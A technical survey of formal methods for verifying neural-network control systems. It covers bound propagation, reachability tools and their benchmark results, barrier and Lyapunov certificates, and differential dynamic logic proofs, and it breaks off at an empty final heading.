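A neural controller adds one step to the reachable-set computation. Each time the controller reads the state, the tool must compute a set containing every action the network could output for the possible states. The tool then carries the set of states forward to the next reading, as it would for any other plant. The precision depends heavily on how much information passes between these two computations.

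### Passing intervals through a network

Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on a network's output from limits on its input. The simplest version passes intervals through one layer at a time. If a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its value before the ReLU lies between −2 and 3. The ReLU turns this into the interval from 0 to 3, which becomes an input to the next layer.

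Interval arithmetic takes little more computation than running the network twice, and the resulting interval always contains the true range. The interval is often far too wide, because the method ignores that all neurons depend on the same inputs. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is 0, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1.

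The same loss can occur between the state and the action. For example, a plant with one state variable might follow x⁺ = x + u, where x⁺ is the state after one step. Its controller is a network with two ReLUs, u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x), and x starts between −1 and 1. Only one ReLU is active at a time, and either way u = −0.5x. Each step therefore halves the state, and the true reachable set after one step is [−0.5, 0.5].

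With interval arithmetic, each ReLU output lies in [0, 1], so u lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and x + u in [−1.5, 1.5]. Each step makes the computed set 1.5 times as wide. A more precise analysis of the network alone would not help, because [−0.5, 0.5] is exactly the range of actions it can output. The error comes from adding this range to the range of x as if any action could occur in any state. For example, the sum includes x = 1 with u = 0.5, although the controller outputs u = −0.5 at x = 1.

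### Linear bounds for an unstable ReLU

Linear bound propagation keeps this connection by enclosing the network's output between two linear functions of its input. Multiplying by weights and adding constants is already linear, so only the activation functions need approximating. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between a and b. If a ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs z, and if b ≤ 0, it outputs zero. If a < 0 < b, the ReLU is unstable, meaning that it could be active or not. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the usual linear bounds for this case:

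αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The lower line passes through the origin and has a slope α that the tool can set.

In the example, a = −1 and b = 1, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. Choosing α = 0.5 gives both lines the same slope. ReLU(x) is then 0.5x plus an error between 0 and 0.5, and ReLU(−x) is −0.5x plus another error in the same range. Substituting both into the controller gives u = −0.5x + e, with e between −0.25 and 0.25. The next state is x⁺ = 0.5x + e, which lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. The computed set now shrinks by a quarter at every step.

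| Method | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | ±1.5 | ±57.7 |
| Linear bounds, same slope | ±0.75 | ±0.056 |
| True set | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |

A different slope can give a better result. With α = 1, x⁺ lies between the lines 0.25x − 0.25 and 0.25x + 0.25, whose extreme values are exactly −0.5 and 0.5. No single slope is best for every network, so the α-CROWN method searches for good slopes by gradient descent.

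For networks with several layers, CROWN, the method on which α-CROWN builds, works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each ReLU by one of its two lines. For a lower bound on the output, use the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
3. Replace the input of each ReLU by its formula in terms of the layer before, and collect the terms.
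4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function that never exceeds the output, and a second pass gives one that never falls below it. When two neurons both output x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the terms cancel in step 3 and the bound is exact. The lines in step 2 require limits a and b for each ReLU, which the tool can find by applying the same procedure to the part of the network that leads up to that ReLU.

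Li and colleagues note that a backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of input boxes at once. This makes it practical to split the input set when the bounds are too loose. In the example, splitting at zero makes both ReLUs stable on each half, so the linear bounds become exact. Interval bounds improve much less, to [−0.5, 1] on the positive half and [−1, 0.5] on the negative half, and their union is as wide as the starting set.

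A tool can also represent each unstable ReLU exactly. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) do this with hybrid zonotopes, which include binary variables (−1 or 1) that let them represent both sides of a ReLU's kink. Each unstable ReLU can double the number of combinations of binary values. To keep the number of binary variables below a chosen limit, Zhang and Xu rank the unstable ReLUs by the area of the triangle between the ReLU and its upper linear bound, then replace some of them with linear bounds.

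### Alternating between controller and plant

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, set out the whole loop for a sample-and-hold controller. Their tool, DiffReach, repeats these steps for every control period:

1. Express the current states as c + Az plus an interval error, where z is a vector of parameters with known ranges. This is a Taylor model with only linear terms.
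2. Use CROWN to bound the network's output by linear functions of the same z.
3. Add the action to the plant's state as a variable that does not change, and carry the enlarged state through the control period in small time steps.
4. Use the set at the end of the period as the start of the next one.

In step 2, DiffReach requires the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope. Together they form one linear function plus an interval error, which is the same form as the state, so the action and state can be combined directly. This restriction can loosen the bounds on the network, but it preserves the link between state and action. In the cruise control problem, a sensible controller brakes harder when the ego car is moving faster. If a tool stores states and actions as separate intervals, its analysis also includes a fast car that receives the weakest braking command. Such impossible combinations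 can build up over 50 readings.

According to Shen and Chou, earlier tools of this kind, including POLAR and CROWN-Reach, typically turned the Taylor model into a box before bounding the network. This may overstate the difference. In the report by Sasaki and colleagues, CROWN-Reach's developers write that they combine Taylor models with CROWN's linear bounds symbolically, which would keep at least part of the dependence that a box discards.

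Akinwande and colleagues extend the idea over time. Their symbolic method bounds the state at each step by linear functions of the starting state and all disturbances so far, which preserves relationships between variables and between time steps. Because the list of disturbances grows with every step, they start with a method that takes less computation and carries only intervals from one step to the next, then refine the result with the symbolic one.

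### The first closed-loop tools

The first tools, from about 2019, differed mainly in how they represented the network for software designed to analyse plants. Sherlock and ReachNN both approximated it by polynomials with an error bound, and ReachNN used Bernstein polynomials. Verisig used the fact that the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function, solves a simple differential equation to turn the network into a hybrid automaton, which Flow* could analyse together with the plant. NNV, the tool that found violations in the harsher cruise control problem, used star sets. These sets are defined by linear inequalities and can be propagated exactly through a ReLU network by splitting them at unstable ReLUs.

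The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that these early approaches often suffered from large over-approximation errors. Verisig 2.0 (2021) and POLAR (2022) reduced these errors by passing Taylor models through the network itself.

### What four tools proved in 2026

Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets because their generators can be multiplied by products of the parameters. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN with Taylor models from Flow*, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the plant. The fourth tool, immrax, propagates intervals or polytopes and treats the controller as acting continuously.

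The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table gives selected results, with a dash where the report lists none.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.12 s | verified, 0.49 s |
| Unicycle | verified, 8.0 s | verified, 10.5 s | – | verified, 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | – | unknown |
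| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | verified, 67 s | – | verified, 825 s |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 s | falsified, 6.1 s | – | falsified, 1.9 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |

All four tools handle cruise control easily, as expected given its large safety margin. The running times give only a rough comparison of the methods, because the tools use different programming languages and immrax solved a slightly different problem.

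The tools differ much more on the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables and a neural network controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The quadrotor's position and velocity each start within ±0.4 of zero in all three directions, and it must settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 s. CROWN-Reach verified this by dividing the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could verify it only when each starting range was reduced to ±0.004, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. JuliaReach's simulations suggested that the controller works from the full set, so its inconclusive result on that set is probably due to the method's limited precision.

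No tool was best on every problem. CORA was about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but it could neither verify nor falsify the requirement for the double pendulum with the "less robust" controller. CROWN-Reach verified that problem with 225 pieces and JuliaReach with 72. The controllers' names are misleading, because all three tools showed that the "more robust" controller violates its requirement, which sets tighter limits on the angles and angular velocities than the requirement for the "less robust" one.

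For the airplane, JuliaReach started a run from the highest value of every variable, which left the safe region within seven control periods. Because ordinary simulation has numerical error, CORA and JuliaReach also confirmed their violating runs by enclosing them in computed sets. The report's immrax result for a benchmark on controlling the orientation of a rigid body is unusable because the results table lists it as falsified, while the text describes it as verified.

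The docking benchmark remained unsolved. A spacecraft starts 70 to 106 m from its target in each of two directions, moving at up to 0.28 m/s in each. For 40 s, its total speed must not exceed 0.2 + 0.002054d, where d is the distance to the target in metres. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit, but CORA's developers also report that the reachable set they computed grew uncontrollably while simulations looked stable.

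Some starting states are within 2% of the speed limit before the controller acts. At the nearest corner of the starting set, d is 99 m and the limit is 0.403 m/s, while the starting speed can be as high as 0.396 m/s. JuliaReach succeeded when the two speed ranges were half as wide, which removes the starts closest to the limit.

In CartPole, a controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. The only positive result came from CORA, and it covered starting ranges 40% as wide as specified, which is 2.6% of the intended volume across four variables. The controller reads the state every 0.02 s over 10 s, so the network and plant computations alternate 500 times, compared with 50 times for cruise control. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate with each exchange.

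The 2026 competition reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the verdicts were essentially the same. The main change was speed. For example, JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote the Taylor-model software.

### Collision advisories and the pilot's response

VerticalCAS advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. It has nine neural networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Every second, the network for the previous advisory scores nine possible advisories, such as "do not descend", and the one with the highest score becomes the new advisory. To compute the system's reachable sets, CROWN-Reach proves at each step that the same advisory has the highest score for every state in the current set.

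In the benchmark, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 ft above an intruder and is descending. It must remain more than 100 ft above or below the intruder at each of the next ten steps. For most advisories the pilot can respond with one of three accelerations, and the requirement covers every sequence of choices. Because some tools cannot handle all choices efficiently, the organisers allow two simplified versions. In one, the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and in the other, the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

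| Starting climb rate | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | verified | verified |
| −22.5 ft/s | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |

The results from CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases, and JuliaReach's results matched them on the four it attempted, which all used the middle acceleration. Without a correction, the aircraft at 28.5 ft/s would enter the forbidden band in little more than a second, which leaves almost no time for an advisory to work.

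The violations also count against the original requirement, because one bad sequence of choices is enough to break it. The system therefore fails at the three faster rates of descent. The positive results at 19.5 ft/s are weaker evidence, because three choices at each of ten steps give up to 59,049 sequences, and each simplified version follows only one rule for choosing among them. Accelerating towards the intruder at every step may not be the worst response, since a different choice at one step can lead to different advisories later.

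### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The navigation benchmark tests whether the training method affects verification. The organisers trained two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs, to steer a robot that must avoid a square obstacle and end near the origin. They trained one with standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase a reward, and the other with a set-based method, in which each update takes account of a whole set of nearby states.

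| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | could not verify | 7.6 s |
| immrax | – | 33 s, 225 pieces |

Both controllers meet the requirement, since CORA and CROWN-Reach verified both. The training affected only how much computation these two tools needed for the proof, by a factor of 181 for CORA, but it determined whether JuliaReach could produce a proof.

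*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares training on sets with adversarial training, which exposes the network to inputs altered to mislead it. In its experiments, adversarially trained controllers improved only against the kind of attack used in training, while set-trained controllers could be verified for large input disturbances.

Shen and Chou use the reachable sets of the closed loop itself in training. They add a penalty λ log(1 + V) to the usual measure of tracking error, where V is the total width of the computed sets over all steps and variables, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The set computation is differentiable, so training can adjust the network's weights to make the sets smaller. Training starts with short horizons and gradually lengthens them, because the sets of an untrained network can become very large. In tests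 on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, the computed sets became much tighter, but tracking or prediction became slightly worse.

The improvement did not last when Shen and Chou ran the quadrotor's neural controller for five times the original test horizon, and 42% of the runs produced sets of infinite size. Splitting the ranges of the three orientation angles reduced this to 24%. Among the runs that stayed finite, splitting also reduced the typical computed volume from 18.6 to 6.2 times the volume that sampled trajectories covered.

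### Running many set computations in parallel

DiffReach is also designed for speed. Ordinary Taylor models are poorly suited to GPUs because their number of terms varies and can grow quickly. DiffReach keeps only the linear terms and, optionally, a limited set of quadratic ones, so every set occupies a table of fixed size and a GPU can advance many sets together.

On a neural model of a plant, it was about 100 times faster than a CROWN method that bounds all time steps jointly, while its sets were slightly larger. On a quadrotor, immrax was slightly faster, but its sets were much larger and up to 95% of them became infinite.

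The time saved can be used for refinement. In one test, dividing the starting set into eight pieces reduced the computed volume from 91.9 to 27.6 and increased the time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Using gradients to refine the result reduced the volume to 18.2 but took 108 milliseconds.

The largest test had six quadrotors joined by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables. DiffReach covered 100 time steps in 0.20 s, compared with 0.14 s for a single quadrotor. In the position variables, its sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the region reached by 100,000 sampled trajectories. Sampling can miss extreme trajectories, so the true excess may be smaller. A robot arm with ten joints was harder despite having only 40 state variables, so the number of variables alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The computed horizontal range of the arm's tip was 1.75 times the sampled range, and still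 1.53 times after 512 splits.

### Replacing Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials

Taylor polynomials are most accurate near their expansion point, but a reachability tool needs a polynomial that is accurate across a whole set. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that this difference matters for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh.

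A Taylor series converges only within the distance from its expansion point to the function's nearest singularity, which can be a complex number even if the function is smooth for all real inputs. The function σ(x/τ), where σ is the sigmoid and τ controls how gradual its transition is, has its singularities nearest to zero at ±iπτ. Its Taylor series around x = 0 therefore converges only for inputs within πτ of zero, or about 0.79 when τ = 0.25. On a wider set of inputs, adding more terms eventually makes the approximation worse.

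Chebyshev polynomials are fitted to the whole interval and have no such limit, although a wider interval requires a higher degree. Xie and Alanwar compare Taylor and Chebyshev enclosures of the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on the interval from −1 to 1. At degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide.

Both versions use the same polynomial-zonotope method except for the choice of polynomial, so any difference in the results comes from that choice. The closed-loop improvements were much smaller than in the illustration. The table compares the widest starting sets that each version could handle with polynomials of degree 4.

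| System | Width with Chebyshev ÷ width with Taylor |
|---|---|
| Cart on a spring, sigmoid and tanh controllers | 1.25 to 1.67 |
| Oscillator with gradually switched damping | 1.09 to 1.16 |
| Cruise control with a tanh controller | 1.05 |
| Systems with polynomial equations | 1.00 |

Even a small gain can decide whether a proof succeeds. On two oscillators, the Taylor version's sets grew out of control after 17 steps in one case and 21 in the other, out of 100, and it returned "unknown", while the Chebyshev version proved the requirement. ReLU controllers showed no gain, because a ReLU has a kink instead of nearby complex singularities, so the method would not help with the ReLU network in the standard cruise control benchmark. Xie and Alanwar's results also apply only to discrete-time versions of the plants, and would need an additional error bound to cover continuous motion.

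### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, the set where the violation appeared can show what needs to change. The harmful action may have come several steps earlier, as when a car brakes too late to stop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that searches backwards from the violation for a point where a different action would still help.

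Their controllers divide the state space into a finite grid of cells and choose one action for each cell. Gradient-based training produces them, but they run as logic circuits, so an engineer can change the action in one cell without affecting any other. Repair proceeds as follows:

1. Compute reachable sets forward until one of them touches an unsafe state.
2. For the set just before the failure, look for other actions that avoid it.
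3. If there are none, go back one step and look for actions that stay safe for one step longer.
4. Find a single controller that satisfies all the repairs together, since two of them may require different actions in the same cell.
5. Recompute the reachable sets from the earliest step that the changes affect.

If ReachECO returns a controller, that controller is safe for the plant model over the stated number of steps. Kresse and colleagues also prove that the procedure always ends. If it tries every available action, it finds a repair whenever the set computation is precise enough to confirm one.

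ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers on a simpler cruise control problem, in which the lead car has constant speed and the only requirement is to avoid a collision. When it was given only the unsafe states, verification and repair took about 19 s on average. When it was also given the states from which a collision is unavoidable, they took about 2 s and changed about 8% of the actions. With the same information, retraining on the failures also produced verified controllers, but took about 25 s and changed 97% of the actions. Another retraining method, which was given only the unsafe states, produced no controller that was safe in every simulation.

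For docking, Kresse and colleagues used a larger starting region than the competition's and required the spacecraft to remain safe until it docked, which took more than 850 steps. ReachECO certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes and another needed changes to five cells. The third had been safe in only 75.9% of simulations, and its repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Kresse and colleagues trained their own grid-based controllers and did not certify the competition's tanh network, so this does not solve the competition benchmark.

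The last test used a car that had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no violations in 1,000 simulations, but its computed reachable set touched an obstacle after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s, and the new controller passed. The simulations had almost never visited some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the repair had removed a rare danger or only states that the over-approximation had added.

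## Certificates that hold for unlimited time

Each control period adds computing time and error to a reachable-set proof, so these proofs normally stop at a fixed horizon. The cruise control benchmark covers 5 s, but a real cruise controller has to be safe however long the trip lasts, as Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*.

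A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state and meets conditions that limit how that number can change as the system moves. Each condition applies to a single state, so checking the conditions replaces the computation over time. If they hold at every relevant state, they hold at every moment of every run.

### Barrier certificates

Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004 as a way to prove safety requirements. For a system ẋ = f(x), a barrier certificate is a function B with three properties:

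- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- ∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 at every state. Here ∇B is the vector of slopes of B, and the product is the rate at which B changes along a run.

To see that these properties imply safety, suppose a run starts in a permitted state and later reaches an unsafe one. B is at most 0 at the start and never increases along the run, so it is at most 0 at the unsafe state. But B is positive at every unsafe state, which is a contradiction.

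If there is a disturbance, the third property must hold for every value the disturbance can take. In discrete time, where state x moves to g(x), the third property becomes B(g(x)) ≤ B(x). The same argument then works step by step, but its conclusion holds only at the instants when the steps occur.

The frictionless spring, with ṗ = v and v̇ = −p, again starts with p and v between −1 and 1. Suppose positions of 1.5 or more are unsafe, and let B = p² + v² − 2. In the starting square, p² + v² is at most 2, so B ≤ 0. At an unsafe position, p² is at least 2.25, so B ≥ 0.25. B changes at the rate 2pv + 2v(−p) = 0 as the spring moves, so it stays at or below 0 and the spring never reaches 1.5. The proof doesn't require a time step or a solution of the equations.

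The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues uses a less strict version. The safe set consists of the states where a function h is at least 0, and the condition is ∇h · f ≥ −αh for some positive α. The margin h can shrink, but no faster than the rate αh, so it stays at or above h(0)e^(−αt), which is never negative.

For the car that brakes at up to 5 m/s² in front of a stationary obstacle, let h be the gap minus the stopping distance v²/10. The condition limits the car's acceleration to 5(αh/v − 1). At 10 m/s with α = 0.5 per second, the limit is 0 when h is 20 m, −2.5 m/s² when h is 10 m, and −5 m/s² when h is zero. A neural controller satisfies the condition if its command stays within the limit at every gap and speed. Full braking satisfies it in every safe state, so h is a control barrier function, meaning that every safe state has an available action that meets the condition.

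### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at an equilibrium, a state in which it can remain, such as a pendulum balanced upright. The function V is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every run. In continuous time this means ∇V · f < 0 away from the equilibrium. In discrete time a common condition is V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), with κ between 0 and 1, so after k steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value. For the small network controller that halves the state at each step, V = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, so κ = 0.75.

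Finding V can be difficult even for a simple system. With friction, the spring follows v̇ = −p − v. The obvious candidate is p² + v², which is proportional to the energy. It fails the strict condition because its rate of change, −2v², is zero whenever the mass momentarily stops. The function 3p² + 2pv + 2v² changes at the rate −2p² − 2v² and passes, so the failure of one candidate does not mean that the system has no valid V.

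When the equations are nonlinear and motor power is limited, a controller usually stabilises the system only from some starting states, which form its region of attraction. Even if V decreases throughout a box around the equilibrium, a run could leave the box and enter unchecked states, so parts of the box may lie outside this region. Li and colleagues therefore certify only the states in the box with V below some level ρ. For every such state x, the verifier must show that V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and that g(x) is still in the box. The next state is then also in the certified set, so the same argument applies at every later step. In continuous time, the verifier must also show that the motion points inward wherever the certified set touches a side of the box.

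### The learner–verifier loop

With a neural controller in the loop, the expression for how V changes contains the whole network, and nobody can find a suitable V by hand. A second neural network can represent V instead. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, uses the term "neural proof" for a set of general conditions together with a trained function that satisfies them. The usual way to construct one is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

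1. Choose a box of states and the structure of the networks for V and, if needed, the controller.
2. Train both networks on sampled states. The training penalty at a state x might be the amount by which V(g(x)) exceeds (1 − κ)V(x), or zero if it does not.
3. Freeze the weights, and have a verifier look for any state in the box that violates the conditions.
4. If the verifier finds one, add it to the samples and return to step 2. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is complete.

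In the friction example, a learner might first propose p² + v². The verifier would return the state p = 1, v = 0, where this function does not decrease. Training on that state would push the learner towards a function with a pv term, such as the one that works.

The verifier in step 3 can be an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any real numbers satisfy a logical formula. Fossil, a tool from Abate's group, uses one. The alternative is bound propagation, which α,β-CROWN uses. It treats the plant, the controller and V as one function and bounds the violation over the whole box, splitting the box where the bound is too loose. It also uses gradients to search for violations, and finding one can end a failed attempt early.

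Training provides no guarantee, because it tests only finitely many states. The final check is sound no matter how the learner found V, because it covers every state in the box.

However, the check is valid only if the theorem behind it holds. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, report that two earlier continuous-time methods did not ensure that the controller's output at the target state would keep the system there. The target was therefore not an equilibrium, and the claimed convergence did not follow. Their controller subtracts the network's output at the target and adds the correct holding action, so the target is an equilibrium for any network weights.

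### Where the check fails

At the equilibrium, V and its decrease are zero, so even a tiny error in the bounds makes the check fail nearby. With V = x² and a state that halves at each step, V decreases by 0.75x². If the bound on this decrease is off by 0.001, the verifier cannot confirm it for |x| below about 0.037, although the decrease is real.

The two-stage method of Li and colleagues leaves out a small set around the equilibrium, where V is below a level c₁, and checks only the band between c₁ and a higher level c₂. The resulting theorem is slightly weaker, because it guarantees that every run starting with V at most c₂ enters the small set in finite time and stays there, but does not guarantee that the run converges to the equilibrium.

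Another solution is to treat the neighbourhood of the equilibrium separately. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. The SMT solver dReal proved the Lyapunov conditions over a larger domain. Near the equilibrium, the equations are almost linear, and the eigenvalues of the linear version all have negative real parts, so small deviations die out.

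The number of state variables is a harder limit because each added variable multiplies the number of pieces, and tight margins require many rounds of splitting. When the loop runs out of time, the controller may be unstable, or it may be stable but V has the wrong shape or the bounds are too loose. An engineer cannot tell which of these is the cause unless a simulation also shows the system failing.

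### What α,β-CROWN has verified

A function can also be trained to be easy to verify. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides the box into pieces and adjusts the weights to reduce the guaranteed bound on the violation over each piece, rather than the violation at single points. During training, it splits the pieces that still fail. The verifier later starts from the resulting pieces instead of the whole box.

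The table shows results for discrete-time models in which the controller and V were both neural networks. The third column gives the estimated volume of the certified region divided by the volume of the box.

| System | State variables | Share of box certified | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 88% | 1.7 min | 1.8 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 8% | 49 min | 2.7 s |
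| Vertical take-off aircraft, moving in a plane | 6 | 0.9% | 1 h | 16 s |
| Quadrotor, moving in a plane | 6 | 1.0% | 1.5 h | 49 s |
| Same quadrotor with estimated state | 8 | 0.1% | 2.0 h | 0.8 h |

The small shares partly reflect geometry. The largest ball that fits in a six-dimensional cube fills only 8% of it, and in eight dimensions only 1.6%. The eight-variable problem includes an estimator's errors because the controller does not observe the full state. An earlier counterexample-based method by Yang and colleagues took 8.9 hours to verify a controller for this problem, and its certified region was 164 times smaller.

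The eight-variable system is also close to the limit of what the method can handle. The number of pieces grew from 44,032 to about 20 million during training, and α,β-CROWN examined 2.7 billion pieces to finish the proof. When α,β-CROWN started from the whole box, it had not finished after 12 hours. Shi and colleagues note that this kind of verification has been feasible only for low-dimensional systems.

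Verification is harder in continuous time because the verifier has to bound the product of V's gradient and the equations of motion, and linear bounds on products are often loose. The two-stage method handled four two-variable systems, some with more than one motor limit, in about 4 s each. dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours on the same problems. For the pole on a cart, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer.

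Li and colleagues could not verify the full Lyapunov condition for the planar quadrotor, which has six variables. They checked only a thin band, with V between 0.2 and 0.20001, which took 58 hours. This proves that runs starting with V at most 0.2 never leave that set, but not that they converge. Their headline figure, a region of attraction about 150,000 times larger than before, is also for this quadrotor and is based on a gradient search that found no violations. For a 12-variable quadrotor, a million simulated runs converged, but longer gradient searches often still found violations of the Lyapunov condition.

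Methods published in 2026 simplify the conditions or speed up the search. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are positive away from the equilibrium for any weights, so the verifier has one fewer condition to check. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) includes disturbances and uses bisection to find the largest region it can certify, repeatedly testing a level halfway between one that passed and one that failed. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports much faster proofs on six systems with disturbances, but states that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

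*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) also includes Lyapunov conditions among its benchmarks. It replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. This removes the trigonometric functions, which many verifiers cannot handle, but a successful proof then applies only to the network's approximation of the quadrotor.

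### Deductive proof of a control envelope

Differential dynamic logic (dL) can be used to prove safety for unlimited time without numerical search over the plant's states. Its formulas contain programs that can choose values, test conditions, follow differential equations and repeat. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of program α. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks each step of a dL proof.

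Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a deliberately simple example. A car at position p > 0 must never reach zero, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The program repeats two parts:

- **Controller:** v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0). Choose any velocity, but continue only if p + Tv is positive.
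- **Plant:** t := 0; p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T. Move at velocity v for at most T seconds.

The controller part is a control envelope, a description of all the actions that the proof allows. It covers cautious and aggressive controllers alike.

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that every round of the program preserves. Here the invariant is p > 0, which holds at the start by assumption. During a round, the car moves in a straight line from p towards p + Tv. Both positions are positive, so every position between them is too. The invariant therefore holds after one round and, by induction, after any number of rounds. T stays a symbol, so the proof covers every reaction time.

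A barrier certificate uses the same kind of reasoning, with B(x) ≤ 0 as the invariant. An invariant in dL, however, can combine several conditions with "and" and "or", and the user normally writes it based on their understanding of the problem.

### Checking the network against the envelope

KeYmaera X cannot reason efficiently about a network with hundreds of neurons. VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, keeps the network out of the dL proof and proceeds in three steps:

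1. Prove in dL that the envelope is safe, using an invariant.
2. Translate the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the allowed next action. A procedure called ModelPlex does this automatically. The same formula can also serve as a runtime monitor.
3. Prove that whenever the state satisfies the invariant, the network's output satisfies this formula.

For the simple car, step 3 requires showing that p > 0 implies p + T·g(p) > 0, where g is the network. This condition doesn't involve the car's motion because step 1 already covers it. If T = 0.5 s and the network computes g(p) = −p, then p + T·g(p) = 0.5p, and the check succeeds. If the network computes g(p) = −p − 0.1, the check fails for 0 < p ≤ 0.1. Teuber and colleagues prove that when the check succeeds, the guarantee for the envelope also holds for the closed loop with the network.

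Prebet and colleagues apply this to a car following another on a highway. Suppose both cars are 5 m long and travel at 30 m/s. The car behind can always brake at 5 m/s² or more, while the one in front might brake at up to 8 m/s². At these rates, the car behind would stop in 90 m and the one in front in 56.25 m. Including the car length, their positions must therefore be more than 38.75 m apart when the car behind starts to brake. If it keeps its speed until its next decision, up to 1 s later, it travels up to 30 m before braking. The network may therefore keep the car's speed only when the positions are more than 68.75 m apart, and must brake when they are between 38.75 m and 68.75 m apart.

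These conditions contain squared speeds, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' algorithm, Mosaic, encloses each nonlinear condition between linear pieces and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. When the verifier reports a violation, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which no ReLU switches between active and zero. The network is linear in that region, so an SMT solver can test the original condition exactly and discard false alarms.

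The largest test used collision-avoidance networks with 270 ReLUs each, for an intruder in level flight. The envelope came from an earlier dL proof by Jeannin and colleagues. The competition's version of this problem covers ten steps from a narrow range of altitudes, whereas this check covered relative heights up to 8,000 ft over unlimited time.

It left out the "clear of conflict" advisory and so covered eight of the nine networks. Two passed, each in about 20 minutes. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, the network's advisory switches from climb to descend, which leads to a near collision 6 s later. The two networks that passed also had counterexamples when the intruder climbs or descends.

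Both highway networks also failed. One network's violations included 538 crashes in the standard simulator. Prebet and colleagues also found that the simulator's default "brake" command did not match the written specification. The command lowered the car's target speed by 5 m/s, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s when told to brake. They had to train new networks with direct control of braking before the proof could apply.

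### What each method asks of the user

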